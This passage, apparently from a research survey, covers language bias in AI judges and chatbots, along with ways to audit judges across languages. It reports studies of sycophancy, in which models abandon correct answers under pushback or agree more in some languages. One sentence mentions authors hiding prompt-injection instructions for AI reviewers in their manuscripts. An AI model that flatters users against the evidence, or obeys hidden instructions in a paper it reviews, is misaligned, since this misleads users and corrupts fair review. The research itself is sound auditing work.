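| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% | 19% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% | 17% | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 55% | 19% |

None of the six had a statistically significant preference for native or non-native writing, and the average scores were nearly identical. The versions did differ enough for a reviewer to notice, because GPT-5.5 favored the native version almost seven times as often as the non-native one when the researchers told it to give substantial weight to style. In a smaller test on 126 papers without that instruction, GPT-5.5 favored native writing when both versions were confident, but this was the only significant result among 12 comparisons.

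The non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, and about two thirds of their sentences were identical to the original. The experiment therefore covers authors who write correct English with a smaller vocabulary and simpler phrases. It did not include papers with real mistakes, such as those in the essays Jadhav and colleagues tested.

Human reviewers may be less neutral. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native-like English. Writing software does not seem to have solved the problem, since Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) reports that discrimination continues.

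Confidence mattered far more than native phrasing. With a cut-off of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21% of the papers, and did the reverse for 3%. It also favored confident non-native writing over hedged native writing, accepting only the former for 24% of the papers and only the latter for 4%. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. So an author has more to lose by adding hedges than to gain by removing the few in a typical paper.

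Hedges also affect what a sentence claims. "The method may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "the method reduces errors", and a reviewer could reasonably value it less. The researchers instructed Claude to keep the strength of every claim the same, but the hedged versions scored lowest of the four on an automatic check of factual consistency. An author who removes hedges to get a better score may claim more than her evidence supports.

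Much of the change in an AI reviewer's verdicts can be chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native version of 11.1% of the papers and only the non-native version of 10.9%, so its decision changed for 22% of them without favoring either version. Its scores also varied widely when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. An author could exploit this variation only by getting several reviews and using the best.

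The language a paper is about can also bias its reviewers, and an author cannot avoid this by writing in better English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a language model to look for biased remarks in human reviews of language technology research. The model flagged 0.37% of reviews of papers about English and 14.79% of reviews of papers about a single non-English language.

Some authors hide instructions to the AI reviewer in their manuscripts. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) found in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* that the effect of these instructions depends on the language they are written in.

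### Which switches could raise a grade

The safest switch for a student is from informal or non-native phrasing to formal standard English in an essay. The difference was about one to two points out of ten with the two models tested, even though they were instructed to ignore style. None of these studies tested an established dialect such as African American English, but the penalties in hiring suggest that standard English would score higher than such dialects too. In mathematics and programming, a student would gain little by rephrasing a correct answer.

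A scholar who switches languages to get a higher score risks a lower one unless she knows which model is grading. She would have scored higher in English with GPT-4o and in Chinese with DeepSeek-V3. Both models are now old, and their successors may score the two languages differently.

A student who is sure of her answer is better off using the language the grader reads best, usually English, because the grader is more likely to mark a right answer wrong in a language where it is less accurate. For the same reason, mixing languages is also risky if the grader is a small model that wasn't trained on mixed-language text. A student who is guessing has less to lose from grading errors, and a lower-resource language might help her with a grader like Jev.

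Researchers could replace much of this guesswork by having current models grade the same student answers, ranging from excellent to wrong, in several languages and publishing the average mark for each quality level. No such study of student work seems to exist yet.

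## Advice and approval that change with the language of the request

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets an answer in seconds and can easily ask again in another language, whereas a job applicant may wait weeks for a verdict and often gets only one. The person seeking advice also has no cut-off to meet. For example, a woman who speaks Hindi and English and wants to quit her job to open a café can describe her plan in both languages, compare the answers and keep the one she likes.

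It is less clear what someone gains by switching languages to get a more favorable answer about her own plans. A job applicant whom an AI judge passes by mistake still gets the interview, but a woman who opens a café on mistaken advice could lose her savings. A more favorable answer helps her directly only if she needs it for something else, such as persuading her bank or getting the chatbot to do a task it refuses to do in English.

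An answer can be more favorable because it agrees more with the user, sounds warmer, permits or endorses more, or contains fewer warnings. These don't always occur together, since a warm answer can still advise against the café.

### Agreement

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions from tweets on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. For each one, they told three models that a friend held the opinion and asked the models for their stance. The table shows how often each model agreed.

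| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

All three models agreed with the opinions more often in Arabic than in English, but Claude also disagreed more often in Arabic. It stayed neutral on 328 of the 353 opinions in English and on only 184 in Arabic. When it took a side, it agreed about as often in both languages, 44% of the time in English and 43% in Arabic. GPT-4o mini disagreed with 39 of the opinions in English and with none of them in Arabic.

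A model may agree with an opinion for reasons that have nothing to do with the user, especially if the opinion is a friend's. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users even when they are wrong, is easier to measure on questions with known answers. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models 200 such questions in six languages, objected to each answer, and counted how often a model gave up a correct one.

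When users objected to its correct answers, Qwen 2.5 changed them most often in English, its most accurate language. On questions about common misconceptions, it changed 64% of its correct answers in English and 10% in Japanese. GPT 5.4 mini changed between 14% and 30%, depending on the language and the set of questions, and no language had the highest rate on both sets. The wording of the objection affected this model more than the language did. It changed 39% to 48% of its correct answers when the user flatly said they were incorrect, but 13% to 18% after milder or more emotional objections.

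In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six small models in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Models preferred the agreeing reply most often in low-resource languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, where the rate was 11 to 36 percentage points higher than in well-resourced ones. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones.

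Qwen 2.5 was in both studies, but the results are compatible because Pokharel and Agrawal tested only languages with plenty of training text. The preferences in Khmer are also hard to interpret. A model that understands neither reply may favor the one with more familiar words, and nobody checked whether the model would write an agreeing answer itself.

### Warmth and warnings

The largest study of tone is Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 real conversations, across 20 languages, in which users gave Claude a subjective task. Claude itself labeled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its replies expressed. The researchers combined values that tend to occur together into four scales, including one from warmth to rigor and one from deference to caution.

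Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and affirmed people's ideas and work more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic, though caution varied less between languages than warmth did. The researchers suggest that if two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, they may come away with different impressions of its quality.

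That example is a conjecture, because the study did not measure whether Claude's verdict on any plan changed. It also did not compare the same requests in different languages. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, but people who write in Arabic may still ask in ways that invite a warmer reply. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Someone who wants encouragement could also switch models, since Sonnet 4.6 was warmer than Opus 4.7.

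*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* reports that other chatbots' answers to dental patients were colder, less personal and more paternalistic in Turkish than in English.

### Endorsement and refusal

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, measured how strongly models endorse government restrictions on human rights. Their 144 scenarios each describe a government restricting one of 24 rights, mildly or severely, in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, and asked 11 models for written opinions. GPT-4.1 then scored each opinion from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement).

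Most models endorsed the restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5, an old model, had the largest gap between languages, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models differed most from one another in Zulu, where averages ranged from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for a version of Qwen 2.5.

Machine translation may have caused some of the differences, because the researchers used it both to translate the scenarios and to turn the replies into English before scoring. The scenarios also don't name a country, so a model may associate "the government" with a different state in each language. Users can shift the replies more with direct instructions than by switching languages. In English, telling the models to defend government authority instead of individual rights raised their average score by 3.10 points.

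A model can refuse a request in one language and help with it in another. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small models on 30 real legal documents in English, French and German. When the prompt began by invoking a supreme court, Llama 3.1 refused 16 documents in English, 3 in French and 4 in German. A court clerk who switched to French would usually have gotten help with a legitimate task. Two of the other models refused almost nothing in any language.

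### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

Many researchers compare models' answers across languages by giving them surveys of values or personality. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two value surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly.

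Language may still have a considerable effect on a model's judgments. Samway and colleagues had some models rate the scenarios with a number as well as in writing, and for several models the two kinds of answer differed considerably. They also cite a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in which trivial changes to a survey's format shifted the answers more than the cultural differences such surveys are meant to detect. Another study they cite, by Shen and colleagues, found only a weak correlation between the values that models report and what they do in concrete situations. A personality score in Hindi therefore reveals little about what a chatbot would tell someone who wants to open a café.

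### Political answers

Answers about politics can favor a government instead of the user, and how much they do can depend on the language of the question. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies on why. In one of them, nine people compared a commercial model's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, the result was no different from chance when the questions were not about China, so the Chinese answers were not just more positive in general.

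The researchers attribute the difference to training data. They searched a large public collection of web text for phrases from news that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates, and found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in.

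To test whether state-coordinated news can change a model's answers, researchers trained Llama 2, a small open model, on additional news of this kind. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the model called it "an autocratic country" before this training and a democracy afterward. The experiment probably overstates the effect in commercial models, because the last text used in training influences a model most.

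The pattern extends beyond China. Researchers compared models' answers about 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, the models gave answers more favorable to the government in that language than in English. The language made little difference for countries with a free press. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The published tests used models that companies have since retired, but the researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern.

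A user who wants a critical account of such a government is therefore more likely to get one by asking in English. Someone who reads only Turkmen or Vietnamese can't compare the answer in their language with the English one, and may assume it is neutral.

### Differences that can be correct

The Turkish speaker in Berlin needs the German rules on notice periods whichever language she asks in, while someone in Ankara needs the Turkish ones. If only the language of a request changes, the substance of good advice should stay the same. The tone may still follow the customs of the language, so some of Claude's extra warmth in Arabic may be appropriate.

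Chatbots often infer which country a question is about from the language it is written in. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* covers 60 legal and administrative topics put to seven models in English and Chinese with no country named. By default, many answers stayed general or compared several countries. When the researchers demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the English answers assumed American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers assumed China's. Asking for a short, direct answer may therefore make a chatbot more likely to assume a country. Naming the country in the question is a better remedy than switching languages, and the researchers recommend that chatbots ask for the country when it is missing.

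Asking in the local language does not reliably produce local law either. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, in 12 languages, 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, although it matched the correct local answer only 26% of the time. Models usually gave the American answer alongside a correct local one, but in 6.5% of responses they gave it instead of the local answer. Models also favored large or Western countries within a language, so a question in Spanish was more likely to get Spain's or Mexico's answer than Honduras's.

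Some medical facts, such as how a drug works, are the same everywhere, but guidelines vary. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, where American doctors estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about 10 variables and doctors in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. The paper also describes a test in which a chatbot for women in India lost points because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

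The same researchers asked 348 professionals whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the culture of the language used. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany chose answers that reflect the culture, as did at least 75% of anthropologists in each country. Because the question didn't separate language from culture, a doctor who wants answers to fit the patient's country, whatever language the patient speaks, had no good option.

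Some differences in medical answers between languages are hard to defend as adaptation to local circumstances. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated the same description of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and recommended a therapist more often in English. The recommendation might reasonably depend on whether therapists are available nearby, but the severity of the symptoms doesn't depend on the language used to describe them. Diagnosis can be much more stable. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports similar results across ten languages for 4,917 cases, though the researchers built the descriptions from standard medical terms, which vary less than a patient's own words.

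No published study seems to have compared the financial advice that models give when asked the same question in different languages. The nearest evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), in which models predicted how willing real people were to take risks. Their predictions were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones, even for people surveyed in Chinese. A chatbot that misjudges how much risk a client will accept could give unsuitable investment advice, but the study did not test this.

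*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments changed with the language but did not simply reproduce the values of the people who speak it. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately varied the language in which the models had to explain their reasoning. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma. A user may therefore get a different verdict just by asking the chatbot to reason in another language.

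## Testing whether a judge is consistent across languages

The call center can check for itself whether its judge favors Hindi. Before using the judge, it can give the judge the same answers in both languages and compare the verdicts. Once applications come in, it can have the judge also score a translation of each one, and can investigate the cases where the two verdicts differ.

Few users of AI judges seem to do either. *Challenges and Recommendations* examined 33 papers, of which 23 compared the judge's verdicts with human or other reference labels in at least one language, only two tested whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check it at all. Some of the 23 checked only English, the language in which a judge is least likely to fail.

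### Judge-LS, step by step

Yin's audit procedure, Judge-LS (for "language-switched"), starts from LLMBar, a public set of 419 items, each a pair of answers with a label for the better one. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 Mini rewrites each item in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English.
2. The judge compares the two answers in all three versions, each time in both orders, which gives six verdicts per item.
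3. The judge compares the better answer in English with its own Chinese translation, again in both orders. The two say the same thing, so it should call a tie.

Yin ran this with four judges, for a total of 13,408 verdicts. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the English one:

Flip(*ℓ*) = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[*y*(*i*, English, *o*) ≠ *y*(*i*, *ℓ*, *o*)]

Here *y*(*i*, *ℓ*, *o*) is the verdict on item *i* in version *ℓ* with the answers in order *o*. The bracket is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match, and *N* is 838 (419 items, each in two orders). The last column of the table shows how often the winner changed when Yin kept everything in English and swapped the two answers.

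| Judge | English to Chinese | English to mixture | Order swapped, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |

The flips occurred even though the prompt included an instruction not to favor any language. Leaving out the 19 items with suspicious translations lowered the range only slightly, from 10.7–14.4% to 9.1–13.8%.

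When the judges compared an answer with its own translation, they called a tie 82% to 98% of the time. When they picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the clearest preference, choosing the Chinese answer in 15.0% of these comparisons and the English one in 2.6%. Yin therefore found no general preference for English.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues did find a preference in most of their judges when the question was in English, but they had the judges choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Yin's comparison has no wrong answer and allows ties. A judge with a mild preference could call a tie every time and still let that preference decide between two different answers of similar quality. The two studies also used different judges, and Chinese was only one of the 14 languages that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested against English.

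The flip rate, like other tests that compare two answers in the same language, can't detect a bonus that the judge gives every answer in that language. An employer who scores answers one at a time therefore has to test the judge on individual answers too.

### What to compare a flip rate with

Switching languages changed the verdict about as often as swapping the order of two English answers. The average flip rate was 12.7% for Chinese and 12.0% for the mixture, compared with 12.1% for the swap. Many of the items are probably hard for these judges to decide, and almost any change will flip the verdict on some of them. Without the swap as a baseline, a reader could easily attribute all of the flips to language.

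Language still had an effect of its own, as the direction of the flips shows. GPT-4.1 Mini was right in 77.9% of the English comparisons and 71.7% of the Chinese ones, and it changed between right and wrong in 14.1% of comparisons. It therefore went from right to wrong in about 10% and from wrong to right in about 4%. If the Chinese version were simply another equally good wording, the two shares would be about the same. All four judges lost accuracy in both other versions, and Yin found every loss statistically significant. However, Yin's tests count the two orders of an item as separate evidence, which makes the weaker results look more certain than they are.

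The order in which the judge read the two answers also mattered more outside English. Swapping them changed the winner in 14.9% of Chinese comparisons and 18.1% of mixed-language ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate more than doubled, from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed-language comparisons. An applicant's result may therefore depend more on whether the judge reads her answer first or second if she mixes languages.

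A translation also rewords a text, so a closer baseline is to reword it in the same language. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured what rewording the judge's instructions does to its verdicts. They used 880 items and 25 judges, and ran each item four times: twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. They then calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

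The second term matters because a judge can give different answers to an identical prompt. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 percentage points when judges chose the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 when they chose the better of two chatbot answers, and 5.7 when they decided whether a statement was true. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5, it lowered agreement by 18.1 points. Much of that loss came from having five ratings to choose from, because it shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers counted only whether a rating was high (4 or 5) or low. A judge that rates applicants from 1 to 5, like the call center's, will often give a different number for reasons unrelated to language.

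Two of Yin's judges were also in this study. Rewording the instructions changed about 10% of Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between chatbot answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a different result about 8% of the time when given the same prompt twice. The items differed from Yin's, but these rates suggest that a good part of the 11% to 14% in Yin's table would have occurred without any Chinese.

The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very erratic. If a judge contradicts itself on a third of identical prompts, its agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much further, and rewording seems to have almost no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard results for any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task. A language audit needs the same rule because otherwise the least reliable judges may look the most consistent across languages.

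In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested judges on both translated and reworded chatbot responses. Six judges answered six yes/no questions about responses on subjects such as finance and hiring, including whether a response was safe and whether it contained warnings. The researchers translated the responses from English into five languages and separately had a model rewrite them in English in ten ways. In 34 of the 36 combinations of judge and question, verdicts agreed more across the languages than across the English rewrites. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on safety, for instance, agreed 87% of the time across languages and 78% across rewrites.

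Language may still bias the judge. The rewrites deliberately changed the tone, confidence and length of the responses, and shortening a response may have removed a warning. A fair baseline would change the wording about as much as a translator does.

Human ratings can also serve as a baseline. If people who read different language versions of a text agree about it but the judge's verdicts differ, the translation is probably not the cause. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), people from several language groups rated how urgent emergencies were, and their ratings largely overlapped. Llama 3.2, however, gave the same gas leak different urgency labels depending on the language.

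### Percentages and agreement beyond chance

A flip rate tells an applicant how often her verdict would change. It says little about whether the judge understands what it reads, because a judge that accepts everything never flips. Fleiss' kappa and similar measures correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This is why GPT-3.5, which accepted nearly every answer to reading questions, had a low kappa even though its verdicts almost always matched. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more extreme case when they had judges decide whether each of 300 responses was a refusal, in six languages. Two of the judges each gave verdicts that agreed across languages 99.89% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.00. A single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts gives exactly these numbers. The judges were consistent, but the test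 contained almost no refusals, so it couldn't show whether they would recognize one in every language. An auditor should report both the agreement rate and a measure like kappa, and include enough items that should pass and enough that should fail.

### Making items with known answers

An auditor needs to know which items deserve to pass, and paying people to label them in every language is expensive. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids this by using software to damage a copy of a good answer. The software cuts off the end, shuffles the sentences, changes numbers, deletes names, or pads the answer by repeating sentences. The original should be better than the damaged copy, so when the judge compares the two in both orders, any vote for the copy counts as a mistake.

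KC tried this on one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen 2.5, with ten good answers in each of four languages. The results go into one reliability score:

*R* = (0.6 · accuracy + 0.4 · order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 · position bias) × (1 − 0.7 · max(0, 2*v* − 1))

Order consistency is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders. Position bias is the absolute difference between how often the original wins when it comes first and when it comes second. The variable *v* is the share of padded copies that beat the original. It lowers the score only when it exceeds one half, which never happened in this test.

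| Language | Accuracy | Order consistency | Position bias | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.09 | 0.714 |
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.07 | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.04 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.08 | 0.550 |

The gap between Hindi and Swahili is 0.164, or 16 points on a scale of 100. This is a relative drop of 23%, which KC mistakenly calls a 23-point gap. Order consistency accounts for much of the gap. In Swahili, swapping the order of the answers changed the result more than half the time. Position bias was small, so the judge wasn't simply picking whichever answer came first. Some of these changes may be noise that would also appear if the judge saw the same order twice.

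The gap is weak evidence about Swahili itself. The ten good answers came from a collection written separately in each language, so the Swahili ones may have been harder to judge. The deliberate damage to the answers may also differ between languages. One method deletes capitalized words, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. Another changes numbers, which does nothing to an answer that contains none. Padding fooled the judge in 3 of 40 verdicts in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%), so even this difference rests on few verdicts.

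The call center could fix most of this by translating the same good answers into both languages and damaging them by hand in the same way in each. It could then have the judge score every answer individually, to see whether it is lenient in Hindi or just worse at telling good answers from bad ones. These problems need different remedies, and the flip rate alone can't distinguish them.

### A bias that came from the test

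An audit can also appear to find a bias that the judge doesn't have. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o mini penalizes hedged answers, such as "I think it is Paris", in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the correct answers when they were confident and only 60% when they were hedged.

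When they read the errors, they found that some Hindi sentence templates were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates, added automatic checks and expanded the test to 320 questions. The judge then accepted 99.84% of confident correct answers and 99.92% of hedged ones, so the penalty had disappeared.

The pilot had only 20 correct answers in each style, and the whole gap came from seven answers. The researchers changed the questions along with the templates, so faulty Hindi may not explain all of the gap. The final test was also very easy, since the judge was given the correct answer and nearly everything passed. The result therefore doesn't contradict the much lower scores that Kharchenko and colleagues found for hedged interview answers, which have no correct answer to check against.

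After the repair, the judge still preferred confident answers to hedged ones when both were correct. It chose the confident answer in 1,276 of 1,280 such cases, although it could have called a tie. When only the hedged answer was correct, the judge almost always chose it (1,277 times). An auditor who had tested only single answers would have missed this preference, and one who tests only pairs can miss others, such as a bonus for Hindi.

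The repaired test still had faulty items. Seven of the judge's ten remaining errors on single answers came from a question about the Moon where the researchers had listed "Luna" as a wrong answer.

Translation mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in several languages, used software to decide whether the agent or the translation had caused each failure. Five linguists reviewed 149 of these decisions. They mostly agreed with the software, but only 68% of the time for Japanese, because several failures it had attributed to the agent were translation defects. Someone who reads both languages should check the item before an auditor attributes a changed verdict to the judge.

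### Checking submissions as they arrive

An audit shows how a judge behaves on average, but it doesn't identify which applicants got the wrong verdict. To find them, the call center can translate each submission into other languages, have the judge evaluate every version, and send the submission to a person when the verdicts differ. This also makes language shopping less effective, because the judge sees an English version even when the applicant chose to answer in Hindi.

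Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested such a rule on software that detects hate speech. The software gives each post a risk score, allows posts below 0.031, flags those above 0.80 and sends the rest to human reviewers. The researchers ran 3,017 English posts through it, along with versions of the same posts in a mixture of Tamil and English. The software's decision changed for 26.5% of the posts. In the mixed versions, the share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, and the share of hateful posts allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%. A person who wants a post allowed, whether it is harmless or hateful, would therefore have a better chance writing it in English only.

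Sending every disagreement to human review reduced the software's errors but gave the reviewers more work. The published rates imply that between 35% and 40% of posts would go to a person. A platform with millions of posts could hardly review that many, but a call center with 300 applicants might be able to review the same share. A more consistent judge would send fewer cases to review. GPT-6.1, for example, gave the same verdict as in English on 97.8% of exam answers.

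If the call center rejected everyone whose verdicts differed between languages instead of reviewing their cases, applicants would need to pass in every language, and many deserving ones would lose their interview.

### Measuring agreement among several versions

Fu and Lu built a more elaborate check called SEMJ, for "self-evolving multilingual judge". It translates an item into *K* languages, gets a yes/no verdict and a reason for each version, and calculates the share of language pairs that agree:

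*a* = [2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] · Σ 1[*yᵢ* = *yⱼ*], summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

With *K* = 4, there are six pairs of verdicts. If all four verdicts match, *a* is 1. If they split 3–1, three pairs agree and *a* is 3/6, or 0.5. If they split 2–2, two pairs agree and *a* is 2/6, or 0.33. Because *a* can't fall between 0.5 and 1, any threshold in that range, including Fu and Lu's 0.8, requires all four verdicts to match. With ten languages, *a* would still be 0.8 if one verdict differed from the other nine. An institution that changes *K* therefore has to recalculate how many verdicts must match to meet its threshold.

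When verdicts disagree, SEMJ shows the judge all the verdicts and reasons and asks it to decide again, for up to three rounds, rather than sending the disagreement to people. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5, a small model, was right with a single verdict, with a majority vote across languages, and with SEMJ.

| Test set | One verdict | Vote across languages | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
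| Wino-X (ambiguous references) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Wino-X-Mt (translations) | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

SEMJ beat a single verdict on all six sets, by 1.4 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of the gain came from having the judge reconsider its verdict. On exam questions, reconsidering in one language raised accuracy to 58.5%, an increase more than half as large as SEMJ's. SEMJ also helped stronger models, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on XCOPA from 82.8% to 85.4%.

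Voting helped slightly on four sets and did much worse than a single verdict on the other two. Fu and Lu's explanation is that the verdicts in different languages are too noisy to count equally. Suppose a judge is right 67% of the time in English and guesses in two other languages. If its errors are independent, a majority of the three is right only 58.5% of the time, because the two guesses can outvote the better verdict. But guessing can't explain a drop all the way to 50%, so the way the researchers paired items with right and wrong answers may also have contributed.

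In what they call an oracle analysis, Fu and Lu found that each added language makes it more likely that at least one verdict is right, which encouraged them to build SEMJ. But the analysis doesn't show that anyone could tell which verdict to trust. When there are only two possible verdicts, any disagreement guarantees that one of them is right, so a judge that flipped a coin in each of four languages would give at least one right verdict on about 94% of the items.

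Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. A judge can make the same mistake in every language, and a check that measures only disagreement won't detect it. With more than three rounds, SEMJ's verdicts became more consistent but less accurate.

Translation quality also limits the check. In SEMJ, the judge translates the items itself, so a model that is weak in Quechua writes a poor Quechua version and then judges it. Its verdict may differ because the translation changed the meaning, and reviewers will spend time on disagreements caused by the translation. Using only languages the judge handles well reduces this problem, but it leaves out the languages in which an applicant's own text is most likely to get a wrong verdict, unless the call center always includes the version she sent.

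Each added language requires another translation and another verdict, and each further round with four languages adds four more verdicts. The fourth language improved accuracy the most, by 2.3 points, while the fifth added only 0.6.

### A minimum audit

A small employer can do without most of this. The call center could start with 200 answers that human raters place near the cut-off, because answers far above or below it will rarely change sides. It should not pick them by the judge's English scores. Some answers are near the cut-off only because the judge happened to score them too low in English, and those would tend to rise in any other language. A bilingual employee checks the translations, and the judge then scores both versions of each answer. With made-up numbers, the result might be:

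| | Passes in Hindi | Fails in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in English | 80 | 8 |
| Fails in English | 34 | 78 |

The verdict flips for 42 of the 200 answers, or 21%. Of these, 34 pass only in Hindi and 8 pass only in English. The acceptance rate is 57% in Hindi and 44% in English, a gap of 13 percentage points. With two languages, the gap is the difference between the two kinds of flips divided by the number of answers, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. Choosing Hindi is an advantage with this judge, but with a judge that had the same flip rate and no gap, it would be as likely to hurt as to help.

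The baseline is how often verdicts flip when the language stays the same. An employer who compares applicants in pairs can measure it by swapping their order and counting how often the winner changes. The call center scores answers one at a time, so it rewords each English answer and has the judge score it again. Suppose this flips 22 verdicts, 12 upward and 10 downward. About half of the 21% flip rate would then have occurred without a change of language. But the rewording produces a gap of only 1 point, so nearly all of the 13-point gap would come from the language.

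If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 34 to 8 would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 audits. The size of the gap is less certain. Its margin of error is about 6 points either way, and halving that would require four times as many answers. The gap applies only to answers near the cut-off. If a quarter of all applicants are in that range and the rest never flip, the gap among all applicants is about 3 points.

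The call center should run the audit with the same software that will process real applications, and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its 1-to-5 rating on nearly 100% of identical prompts when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, but on 68% when they ran it inside an agent program.

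## Correcting scores and cut-offs for each language

An employer whose audit shows that a judge favors Hindi can keep the judge and correct its scores. The simplest correction uses a parallel set to find each language's offset, the distance between that language's average score and the overall average, and subtracts it from every score in the language:

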